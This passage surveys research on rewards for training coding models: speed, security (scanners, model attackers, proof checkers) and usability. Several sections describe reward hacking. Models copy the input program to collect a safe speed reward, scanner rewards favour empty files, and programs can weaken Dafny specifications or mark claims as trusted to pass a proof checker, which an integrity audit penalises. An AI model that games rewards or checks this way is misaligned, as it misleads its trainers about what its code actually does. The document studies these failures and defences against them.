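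Jing and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested it on 306 others. The share of its programs that were correct rose from 11.1 to 54.6 per cent, and the share that were at least as fast as the expert's rose from 5.6 to 25.8 per cent. Training on correctness alone produced nearly as many correct programs (50.0 per cent), but only 16.3 per cent were at least as fast as the expert's. Training on run time alone produced fewer correct programs (37.9 per cent) and only slightly more that were at least as fast as the expert's (17.7 per cent).

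The comparison between full and correctness-only rewards makes sense, but some other differences are hard to explain. Removing only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert lowered the share of correct programs by about 15 percentage points. Differences that large may partly reflect chance, and Jing and colleagues say their results can't establish that each part of the reward is necessary. On tasks from another benchmark, the trained model's programs were only 3.9 per cent faster than the original model's.

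Without this training, GPT-5.4 matched or beat the expert's time on 50.7 per cent of the test tasks. For a model that good, the limit already removes the incentive to write faster programs for about half the tasks.

A trainer could raise the limit by replacing the expert's program with a faster, model-written one. Jing and colleagues tried something similar. They used GPT-5.4's programs as the reference instead of the experts', and 25.5 per cent of the trained model's programs still matched the experts. In principle, each new fastest program could become the next target. But the timing would have to be very reliable, because a single measurement that was too fast by chance could set a target that no program can reach.

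### Raw speed-up and the temptation to copy

Researchers have also trained models on the raw speed-up, which isn't capped by human performance. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) did this for assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions. Programmers usually leave this code to a compiler, which translates a language such as C and applies optimisation rules that experts have refined for decades. Searching for a program faster than the compiler's output, ideally the fastest possible, is called superoptimisation.

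Earlier superoptimisers searched through possible instruction sequences and proved that the new program did the same as the old one. This restricted them to programs without loops, typically of up to 15 instructions. Wei and colleagues collected programs that contain loops and average 130 lines. They gave a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters each C program and the assembly that the compiler gcc produced from it at its highest optimisation level. If the model's new assembly failed any test, the reward was zero. Otherwise, the reward was the running time of gcc's assembly divided by that of the model's, with no upper limit in the formula.

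Training raised the share of programs that passed the tests from 61.4 to 95.0 per cent and the average speed-up from 1.10 to 1.46. Claude Opus 4, the best of the 23 models tested without this training, averaged 1.43 but passed only 51.5 per cent of the time. These averages count every failure as 1, because a user could keep the compiler's version. Without the failures, Claude's average speed-up is about 1.8 and the small trained model's is about 1.5, so the trained model's main advantage was that its programs nearly always worked. Claude may, however, have succeeded mostly on programs with more room for improvement.

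The speed-up does not show that the model is a better optimiser than the engineers who wrote gcc, because a compiler has to preserve a program's behaviour on every input, while the model's code only had to pass tests. Those tests ran 96.2 per cent of the lines, but some of the speed-up may still come from omitting work that only untested inputs need. *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization* (Wei, 2026), by SuperCoder's first author, acknowledges that such assembly lacks correctness guarantees.

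An unlimited reward can also produce no improvement. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked a small Qwen model to speed up C++ programs. The reward was the speed-up, or zero if the program was wrong. They timed the programs on a simulated processor, so noise was not a problem. At the start, 74.4 per cent of the model's attempts were wrong, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster.

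The model could earn a reward of 1 every time by copying the program it was given. If a real rewrite worked one time in three and doubled the speed when it worked, its average reward would be 0.67, so a method that maximises the average would favour copying. This happened with GRPO and a similar method, RLOO. More than 98 per cent of the programs became correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original.

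The paper's method, TailRL, gives more weight to rare high rewards. For every level of reward, it divides one unit of credit equally among the attempts that exceed that level. Suppose that four of eight attempts are wrong, three copy the original program and one runs 1.5 times as fast. The four correct programs share the credit for levels up to 1, so each gets 0.25. The fastest also gets all the credit for levels between 1 and 1.5, which brings its total to 0.75. After subtracting the group's mean, the fast program has an advantage of 0.56 and each copy has 0.06. If the reward were simply the speed-up, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.44. TailRL therefore makes the fast program's advantage nine times a copy's, instead of about twice.

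Trained this way, the model kept attempting real rewrites. It wrote more incorrect programs than under GRPO, but its average reward during training reached 2.92. On new problems, the best of its 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original program. The mathematics behind TailRL assumes that rewards have an upper bound, but that bound need not be based on human programs.

SuperCoder was also trained to maximise the average speed-up, but it didn't collapse into copying. Its starting model got many more programs right, so attempting a rewrite was probably less risky. Collapse is a risk on tasks where good rewrites are rare, and those are the tasks where a model would have to improve most to surpass the best humans.

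### Searching for one fast program

A computer can also search for a single fast program: it proposes one, runs it, keeps it if it scores well, and repeats.

AlphaDev, which DeepMind announced in 2023, searched for short assembly routines that sort a few numbers. It treated the task as a game in which each move adds an instruction, and used AlphaZero-style RL with a reward for correctness and speed. For three numbers, it found a routine with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The human version computed the smallest of three numbers even though an earlier step had already ordered two of them, so it only needed to compare two. The developers of a widely used C++ library adopted routines that AlphaDev found. The trained system could search through instructions but couldn't do a programmer's other work.

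Later systems use a language model to propose the programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, searched for programs that build mathematical objects. One program produced the largest set then known of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve extended the idea in 2025 to larger programs in any language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure and applies it to computing on encrypted data.

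1. A person supplies a starting program, instructions for the task and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator compiles and runs each new program and scores it.
5. The system adds the best correct programs to the database and returns to step 2.

The system keeps some slower programs along with the highest scorers, because a slower program may lead to a faster one later. To do this, it may develop several separate populations or keep the best program of each length and complexity.

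AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of numbers. The usual method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved it on 14, so it fell short on two. The score was the number of multiplications, which a script can count exactly, so the search avoided the problems of timing.

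Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because a program can split them into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and apply the method again at each level. For matrices with 16,384 rows, seven levels cut the number of multiplications by about 13 per cent, to (48/49)⁷ of the original. The program won't necessarily run 13 per cent faster, since additions and moving data also take time.

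Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own software. In 2025 it reported a 23 per cent speed-up in a routine used to train its Gemini models, which shortened the training by 1 per cent. Other groups have built their own versions. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites OpenEvolve, which is open source, and KernelFoundry, which optimises code for GPUs.

These results support the first premise, that a model can sometimes produce a better program than the best human one, but they provide little evidence about the third. An AlphaEvolve search doesn't change the language model's parameters, so the next user who asks the model for a fast program benefits only if someone supplies the program the search found.

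Failed attempts also do less harm in search than in training. Search can use the raw speed-up without leading the model to just produce copies, because only the best program counts and a thousand failed attempts waste only computation. Producing a better programmer still requires training a model on the programs that search finds. Wei and colleagues did this on a small scale by training a model on the best of eight attempts at each assembly program.

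### How much faster agents make real software

Most of these experiments used short programs, but in real software an agent first has to find which part is slow. Two benchmarks from 2025 take their tasks from changes that developers made to speed up existing projects. In *GSO* (2025), the agent gets the code as it was before such a change, with tests for correctness and run time. The developer's version sets the target.

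SWE-fficiency also compares agents with experts. Chambon and colleagues report that when the benchmark came out, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that is now a year old, wrote correct changes 81 per cent of the time but achieved only 4.1 per cent of the experts' speed-up. The agent was evidently much better at changing the code without breaking it than at making it fast.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 current agents on 32 scientific applications. Each agent was given a working program and eight hours to speed it up. One program simulates airflow around a wing section. The agent could change the algorithm, the code or the compiler settings, and could test its work any number of times. A separate program then checked and timed the final version, partly on inputs the agent had not seen.

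Of the 512 final programs, 472 (92 per cent) were correct. Speed-ups varied much more than correctness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 23 of the 32 programs at least twice as fast, while GPT-6.1 Terra did so for only 8. Among the fourteen agents below the top two, 125 of 412 correct programs were less than 1.25 times as fast as the original. GPT-6.1 Terra got all 32 programs right but saved less time overall than Kimi K3, which got 28 right.

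| Agent's model | Average time saved | Average speed-up (geometric mean) | At least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 68.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42 | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40 | 53.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.92 | 25.0% |

The ranking of the two Claude models depends on the formula. Opus 5.5 comes second to the other Claude model on time saved, partly because its provider's safety system stopped three of its runs, which count as failures, but it has the higher average speed-up. A program that becomes 50 times as fast saves 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one that becomes 10 times as fast, so an exceptional speed-up adds little to the score for time saved. Each agent had only one scored run per task, and repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra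 varied by about 2.5 points, so small gaps in the table mean little.

Liu and colleagues also found that the value of one change can depend on another. In a program that simulates quantum computers, one edit made the program only 1.01 times as fast on its own, but 6.4 times as fast once a second edit was in place. An agent that tested each edit separately and kept only those that helped immediately would probably have discarded it. In a chemistry program, the same source code ran between 0.29 and 2.12 times as fast as the original, depending on the build and run-time settings. Yet only 40 of 476 runs in an earlier version of the benchmark changed how the compiler built the program.

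The benchmark shows that the best agents can find large savings in serious software. It can't show that they find more than a performance engineer would in the same eight hours, because it only measures improvement over the supplied program.

Anthropic reports the fastest progress. It gives each new model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run faster. The reported speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, or from 67 to 98 per cent of running time saved. Anthropic chose the task and measured the results itself, and the size of the speed-up depends partly on how slow the starting code was. But the task stayed the same while the models changed, so the figures are better evidence that models have improved at optimisation than that they have surpassed the best human engineers.

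## Attacks and proofs as training signals for security

A timer measures how fast a program ran on the inputs somebody tried, but security also depends on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a test of a web service that shows customers their invoices can check that Anna gets her own invoices when she asks for them. Security requires that no request lets her see Ben's, and there are far more possible requests than anyone could send.

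If a program misbehaves on one input in a billion, most users will never notice, and a million random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the fault. An attacker studies the program to find an input that triggers the fault, rather than picking inputs at random. Let *q*(*p*, *x*) be 1 if program *p* behaves safely on input *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. A test suite estimates the average of *q* over inputs that somebody chose, but security is the minimum of *q* over all inputs, which is 0 if the program is unsafe on even one.

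Masud and colleagues found that work on detecting and repairing security flaws often lacked a reliable check that ran the code, and relied on comparisons with labelled examples. A trainer can instead use a scanner that looks for suspicious code, a model that attacks the program, or a mathematical proof.

### How secure model-written code is

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. A program counts as correct and secure only if it passes the functional tests and then withstands all of the benchmark's attacks (*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, 2026). When BaxBench came out, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

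The newer SusVibes has 186 tasks that add a feature to an existing Python project. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, ran several models on it in three harnesses. On average, DeepSeek V4 Pro's changes passed the functional tests on 81.9 per cent of tasks and met the security criterion on 20.8 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 62.5 and 19.0 per cent. A public leaderboard, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, shows a similar gap. In its April 2026 results, the best functional score was 84.9 per cent and the best security score was 24 per cent.

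These scores don't show that models write less secure code than people do. According to *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which introduced SusVibes, a human developer first wrote each of these features with a security flaw that somebody later fixed. The original developers would therefore score zero on security, and the people who fixed the flaws would presumably score close to 100 per cent. The prompt also leaves out the security risk, because it is meant to resemble an ordinary user's request.

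Other comparisons mostly favour people. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites studies that found more security problems in model-written code than in human-written code. But some of those studies counted scanner warnings, which is a poor measure, and models have improved since. Egli and Balebako point out in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) that researchers still have no standard method for such comparisons. It is therefore an open question whether today's best models write more secure code than a careful professional.

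Agents may write working but insecure code partly because they stop too early. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, whose code was less secure, on SusVibes tasks where both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for security requirements that the request didn't state. Training that rewards only passing functional tests gives a model little incentive to continue once those tests pass.

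### Rewarding the absence of warnings

A scanner, or static analyser, reads code without running it and reports patterns that often lead to security problems. For example, the Python scanner Bandit warns about `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Scanners are convenient as rewards because they take little compute and give the same result every time for the same code.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined a scanner with tests:

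*R* = 0.6 × *R*_func + 0.4 × *R*_sec

*R*_sec is 1 if Bandit finds no problems and falls towards 0 as the problems become more numerous or more severe. *R*_func is 0.2 if the program is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests the program passes. This partial credit was meant to help a weak model that almost never passes a test.

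The formula gives an empty file a higher reward than a fully working program with the worst possible scan result. The last column shows the rewards if a correctness gate gave security credit only when every test passes.

| Program | *R*_func | *R*_sec | Reward | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Prints "hello" and passes no tests | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
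| Passes every test, worst possible scan | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Passes every test, no warnings | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sijwali and Saha tried their reward on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and evaluated each version on only 20 prompts. The best version wrote valid Python for 60 per cent of them, up from 45 per cent before RL. It passed at least one test on one prompt, while the version before RL passed none. Bandit flagged no issues in any version's programs, even though 40 to 85 per cent of each version's programs weren't valid Python. The security term therefore couldn't distinguish the versions, and the pilot can't show whether the reward makes code safer.

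Sijwali and Saha had earlier compared three untrained models on a larger set of problems. The weakest programmer looked the most secure, but a scanner also has less to flag in code that does less. StarCoder2-7B passed all the tests on 1.3 per cent of problems, and 99.7 per cent of its programs had no security findings. DeepSeek-6.7B passed on 14.3 per cent of problems, and 96.3 per cent of its programs had no findings.

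In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained two small models with a reward based only on warnings from Ruff, a general code checker. This could lead to shorter programs that triggered fewer warnings but were no more reliably correct. Adding test results to the reward reduced the problem. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) addresses this problem in evaluation by giving less credit for secure code that doesn't work.

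*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports a counterexample with DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it token by token. DiffuCoder solved 67.1 per cent of HumanEval when trained with static checks as the only reward, compared with 53.9 per cent when the reward came from running the code. The study suggests that static checks help when a model passes too few tests to learn from the test results. The advantage almost disappeared on the harder problems of LiveCodeBench (15.5 against 14.9 per cent), and a second diffusion model benefited less.

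Even with a gate, the scanner's accuracy limits how useful a scanner reward can be. Le and colleagues tested CodeQL, a widely used scanner, on programs whose security they could establish by running them. It caught 33.6 per cent of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18.0 per cent of the secure ones. If half of a model's working programs are insecure, about 55 per cent of those that CodeQL passes will be secure, compared with 50 per cent if they were chosen at random. GPT-5.2 did little better when it judged security by reading the code. It was right 61 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged about half of the secure cases.

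### Rewarding code that survives an attack

Running an attack gives much better evidence of a flaw than reading the code, because a successful attack proves that the flaw is real. The simplest way to do this is with a fixed set of security tests. Wang and colleagues used such tests, with a gated reward, to train Qwen 3.5 35B to write secure code. A change earned 1 if it passed both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests, and −0.5 if it failed both. An agent that delivered no change got −1.

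Before RL, the model trained on examples of secure coding, planning for security and writing security tests. Together, this training and RL raised the share of BaxBench programs that were correct and secure by 6.9 percentage points. The share also rose, from 10.7 to 17.9 per cent, on 140 BaxBench tasks involving kinds of weakness absent from the training tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which measures general programming, rose from 60.9 to 63.4 per cent.

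RL worked less well where secure solutions were rare. About 30 per cent of the model's attempts earned the full reward when it wrote web applications from scratch, but only 15 per cent did when it changed existing projects. For one kind of weakness, no attempt succeeded during training.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried another method for such tasks. They gave a copy of the model a hint about the relevant weakness, then trained the model to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing the hint. Because the model gets a signal at every token, it can learn even from failed attempts. On SusVibes tasks with unfamiliar weaknesses, this method raised the share of secure solutions from 7.7 to 19.2 per cent, while RL raised it to 15.4 per cent. The hints came from records of known flaws, so someone had to find those flaws first.

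### Models as attackers

A fixed set of tests covers only the attacks that its writers thought of. Le and colleagues built FALCON, a system in which a second model writes attacks for each new task. This attacker proposes ways to make the program misbehave, but doesn't decide whether they worked. FALCON runs each attempt in an isolated environment and records what happens, and a separate verifier checks the record for a security violation. FALCON also discards attempts in which the attacker itself caused the apparent violation, which happened in about 11 per cent of cases on SusVibes.

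An experiment with GPT-5.4 mini shows why it matters that the attacker doesn't also decide what the right output is. The model revised its programs over five rounds using different kinds of feedback, and hidden tests measured the result. With FALCON's feedback, the share of programs that were correct and secure rose from 61.3 to 86.6 per cent. When the attacker also decided what the right output was, that share fell by 1.7 points, although by the attacker's own verdicts the programs had improved by 11.8 points.

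When FALCON is used in training, it provides half of the reward, and the other half is the share of functional tests the program passes. FALCON's half is 0 if an attack demonstrably succeeds and 1 otherwise. Le and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 655 tasks and compared this reward with a static analyser, with a model trained to score security, and with combinations of them. The table gives the percentage of 164 new tasks for which each trained model wrote a correct and secure program.

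| Source of the security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| Static analyser | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| Analyser and learned scorer | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| Attacks | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| Attacks and analyser | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| Attacks and learned scorer | 52.0 | 77.3 |

Every model's reward rose steadily throughout training, but the smaller model eventually got worse on the new tasks when trained with the analyser or the learned scorer alone. Combining those two didn't help, but adding either one to the attacks did. A likely reason is that the attacks keep the reward tied to what the program does, while the other signals can catch flaws that no attack exposed.

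This reward gives credit for security even to programs that don't work. A program that does nothing and resists every attack gets 0.5, the same as one that passes all its functional tests but fails to resist an attack. The models still learned to write working code, probably because the tasks were easy enough that they could earn both halves of the reward. On harder tasks, writing a program that does nothing might be a more reliable way to earn reward.

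### The attacker sets the limit

If the attacker misses a flaw, the program with the flaw gets the same reward as a secure one. Suppose that one in ten of a model's working programs is secure, and that the attacker never breaks a secure one. The formula for false passes in test suites then shows how many of the rewarded programs are really secure:

| Share of insecure programs the attacker breaks | Secure share of the rewarded programs |
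|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

An attacker that breaks 99 per cent of insecure programs misses only a tenth as many as one that breaks 90 per cent, which makes a large difference. Le and colleagues found that stronger attackers, and attackers with more attempts, succeeded more often and exposed more kinds of weakness. Using the same model as attacker and author saves money, but the model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

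Attackers also have to keep changing. To save computation in their RL experiments, Le and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write all the attacks in advance, but they warn that a model may adapt to a fixed set of attacks. One alternative is to train the attacker and defender together, as in chess self-play. But Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer Pressure* that a defender's training reward also rises when its attacker stops improving, so a rising reward can't show that the defender is getting better.

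Research on ordinary correctness also suggests that harder checks make better rewards. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (*EvolveCoder*, 2026) repeatedly rewrote test cases after seeing how candidate programs behaved on them, which lowered the share of first attempts that passed from 43.8 to 31.2 per cent. Training on the resulting problems improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by an average of 4.2 points on four other benchmarks.

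### How able the attackers have become

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether automated systems could find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real projects. DARPA reported that in the final in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software, and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems combined language models with older tools for testing and analysing programs, so the results were not due to the models alone.

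*LLMs + Security = Trouble* reports that by early 2026, tools based on language models were finding unknown flaws even in code that had already undergone heavy automated testing or review by expert human testers. This ability may matter more for training than how secure the models' own code is, because a reward based on what these tools find can penalise flaws that human experts overlook.

Newer models differ less in this ability than in price. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) measures how well models find and patch security bugs. On 5 November 2026, Wonder led with 80.4 per cent at $3.66 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4 per cent at 5 cents per test. If examining one program cost about as much as one of these tests, a short RL run with 40,000 attempts would cost about $146,000 with Wonder and $2,000 with MiMo. Even Wonder's score is far below the 99 per cent in the table above.

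Models can also write the security tests. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) generates new web-application tasks together with functional tests and attacks. Its attacks largely matched those that experts had written for BaxBench, and were more thorough. With this method, models can produce many more training tasks than experts could write.

People who attack real software can use these models too. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding security flaws, and Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. Security therefore also differs from speed in that a program that resisted every attacker last year may not resist this year's, even though it still runs as fast on the same computer. This means a training reward based on last year's attackers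 becomes outdated.

### Proving that a program is correct

A proof can cover every possible input, including those no attacker has thought of. It needs a specification (an exact statement of what the program must do) and a proof checker (software that accepts the program only if it can establish that the program always meets the specification).

Sorting a list of numbers is a good example. An obvious specification is that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification must therefore also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, this takes two lines beginning with `ensures`:

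```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The second line uses `multiset` because ordinary sets ignore repeats. If it compared ordinary sets, a program could turn `[3, 1, 3]` into `[1, 3]` and still pass.

The checker breaks the specification into smaller logical claims, called proof obligations, and tries to prove each one automatically. It often needs the programmer's help with loops. Suppose the program works through the list and puts one more number in its place in each round. The programmer can add a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every round, such as "the first *n* numbers are in order, and the list still contains the original numbers". This is true at the start, when *n* is 0. If each round preserves it and increases *n* by one, it is also true at the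 end, when *n* is the length of the list, so the whole list is sorted. Writing invariants takes skill, and models are much worse at it than at writing the program itself.

### Using the proof checker as a reward

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward from a proof checker. In the main task, the model gets a specification and has to write both the program and its proof. In up to 20 turns, it can run the program, use the checker to see which obligations failed, and submit versions, the best of which counts.

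A reward for complete proofs only would give a weak model almost nothing to learn from, so Ma and colleagues also give credit for the obligations that a program meets. They sort them into categories, such as what must be true when the program ends and whether it stays within the bounds of its lists. The score is a weighted average of the share met in each category:

Ω = Σ *w*_c *r*_c / Σ *w*_c

For example, suppose a program meets one of two requirements on its final result (weight 1.0) and all four of its safety requirements (weight 0.5), and the task has no other kinds of requirement. Then Ω is (1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.67. The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones.

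A model could also cheat by weakening the specification, or by telling the checker to take a claim on trust. An integrity audit looks for both. It extracts the specification from every submission and requires it to match the original exactly, and it searches for instructions that let the checker skip a proof. The audit's findings outweigh the checker's verdict, as the scores show:

| Outcome | Score |
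|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Accepted by the checker, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Claims taken on trust | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues used two sets of tasks. DafnyBench consists of programs that people wrote and proved in Dafny. SWE-Proof starts from real bug reports and feature requests in Python projects, and asks for a small Python program that captures the required behaviour, with a proof. After training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 93.5 per cent of new DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1 per cent, and 100 per cent of SWE-Proof tasks, up from 56.3 per cent. Some of the improvement came from a second model, trained only to write proofs, that helped complete the first model's submissions. Without it, the first model solved 88.7 per cent of the DafnyBench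 tasks and 87.5 per cent of the SWE-Proof tasks.

With a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else, the DafnyBench result was only 71.0 per cent. Training on people's finished proofs lowered it to 53.2 per cent. Partial credit for incomplete proofs helped a great deal, although partial credit for tests had led models towards the wrong algorithm in earlier experiments on contest problems. One reason may be that a complete proof earns a large bonus, so an incomplete one can never score nearly as well.

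The trained models also improved on three sets of tasks that were absent from training:

| Tasks | Language or checker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Dafny | Dafny, used in training | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | Python checker, used in training | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| HumanEval-Verus | Rust, not used in training | 17.2% | 36.6% |

The improvement in Rust is the best evidence that the model learned something general about writing provable programs, although it still fails most of the Rust tasks. All these figures may be slightly too high, because Ma and colleagues report the version of each model that did best on the held-out tasks. Smaller models gained much less on DafnyBench, between 8 and 13 points.

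People had already written and proved the DafnyBench programs, so the results don't show a model surpassing human programmers. The trained model also scored below a larger one, Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 97.6 per cent of the tasks without this training. Like a pass-or-fail test suite, a proof checker can't rank two programs that both satisfy the specification, but a proof covers every input, so an attacker can't look for untested ones.

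### What a proof leaves out

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. *SpecRL* (2026) addresses this by training models to write specifications for existing programs. A specification can pass the checker and still allow results that the program never produces, as "the output is in order" does for a sorting program. SpecRL therefore gives a higher reward to specifications that reject more of these results. This reward makes specifications more exact, but it also ties them to what the program already does. If the invoice service shows Anna one of Ben's invoices, a specification that describes the service perfectly will allow that.

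The proof also covers only the part of the system that the specification describes. A proof that customers see only their own invoices may assume that the login system has identified them correctly. It may also rely on a database, operating system and processor that nobody has verified. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues asked the model to change the real project as well as write the small proved program. After training, the proofs succeeded for 88.1 per cent of the tasks, but only 72.5 per cent of the changes to the project passed its tests. Some of the difference may come from faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, which the experiment used. But the proofs covered only the small programs, so they could easily miss mistakes in the project itself.

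Specifications can also be long. The median specification is 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 lines in SWE-Proof, where each one covers the behaviour behind a single bug fix or feature. Someone has to write and check those lines, and the people who asked for the software may not be able to read them.

Some specifications take almost no effort to write. Proof checkers such as Dafny's automatically require every program to stay within the bounds of its lists, which rules out a whole class of security flaws. When a model speeds up an existing program, the old program can serve as the specification, as it did for the early superoptimisers. But a company that runs an invoicing service has to decide who may see whose invoices, and somebody there has to state that rule exactly before a model can prove that a program follows it.

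## Judging usability and maintainability

If a company can state exactly who may see which invoices, a proof checker can enforce that rule. A proof checker can't enforce requirements like "customers find the invoice they need" or "a new programmer can change the tax rules next year", because they depend on what people will do with the software.

Usability is how well users can do what they came for. If Anna opens the invoice service to download her March invoice, it matters whether she succeeds, how long she takes and how many mistakes she makes. Maintainability is how easily programmers, often not the original ones, can understand the code and change it without breaking it. Suppose the service's author wrote the tax rate into forty places in the code. The service works and passes every test, but when the government changes the rate, a programmer has to find and update all forty.

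No script can compute either quality from the program alone, so a trainer has to measure something else instead.

| Substitute | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion by test users | Whether those users can do those tasks | Slow and expensive |
| Choice between two versions | Which version judges prefer | Judges overlook things |
| A maintainer's decision to merge | Whether someone responsible for the project would accept the change | Few people are qualified, and they disagree |
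| Static quality score | Known warning signs in the code | The warning signs may not matter |
| Cost of later changes | How hard those changes turn out to be | The result comes late |

### Users as judges of an interface

Watching people use a program is the best evidence of usability, but RL needs far more of it than people can supply. A short run of 40,000 attempts, with five test users spending ten minutes on each, would take about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. Five users are also too few to compare two good interfaces reliably. If 80 per cent of users can complete a task with one version and 60 per cent with another, a test with five users per version will rank the better one higher only 64 per cent of the time. The two will tie 21 per cent of the time, and the worse one will rank higher 14 per cent of the time.

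A company with many users can learn from their ordinary behavior, such as abandoning a task halfway or undoing a change. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, reports that developers still use such feedback mostly offline, extracting it from old logs for the next round of training.

Public contests collect preferences more quickly. On WebDev Arena, which opened in late 2024, a visitor describes a website, two anonymous models each build it, and the visitor votes for one. The visitor knows what they wanted and can try both versions, so the vote can reflect a broken button or a confusing menu. It is less likely to reflect whether other people could use the site, or whether it would still be convenient after a month. The contest also compares models only with one another, so a high rating isn't evidence that a model designs better than professional designers.

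### Turning comparisons into a reward

A reward model learns from such choices by giving each program a score. Developers usually assume that the chance of a judge preferring program A to program B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

If two programs have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen by the judge. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring program a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 points gives it an 88 per cent chance. For each pair in the training data, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen program scored 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss.

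The gap between two programs' scores measures how reliably judges prefer one to the other, which may differ from how much better it is. Suppose 95 per cent of reviewers prefer a version with tidy comments, but only 60 per cent prefer a version that keeps the tax rate in one place, because the others don't notice the difference. The gap would be 2.9 points for the comments and 0.4 for the better design, so a coding model trained on these scores would get about seven times as much reward for the comments.

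Reward models for code have mostly learned to judge correctness. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained a family of them to judge five criteria, using more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Many of the pairs come from GitHub. If a programmer changed a file to make it easier to read, the later version counts as the preferred one. Language models discarded changes with mixed or unclear purposes and wrote a matching request for each pair. The researchers then tested more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 other pairs. The table shows how often the largest Themis model and the best earlier model for each criterion picked the preferred program. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

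| Criterion | Themis, 32 billion parameters | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 94.3% | 88.8% |
| Speed | 85.0% | 67.1% |
| Memory use | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Readability and maintainability | 87.6% | 75.5% |
| Security | 94.6% | 78.3% |

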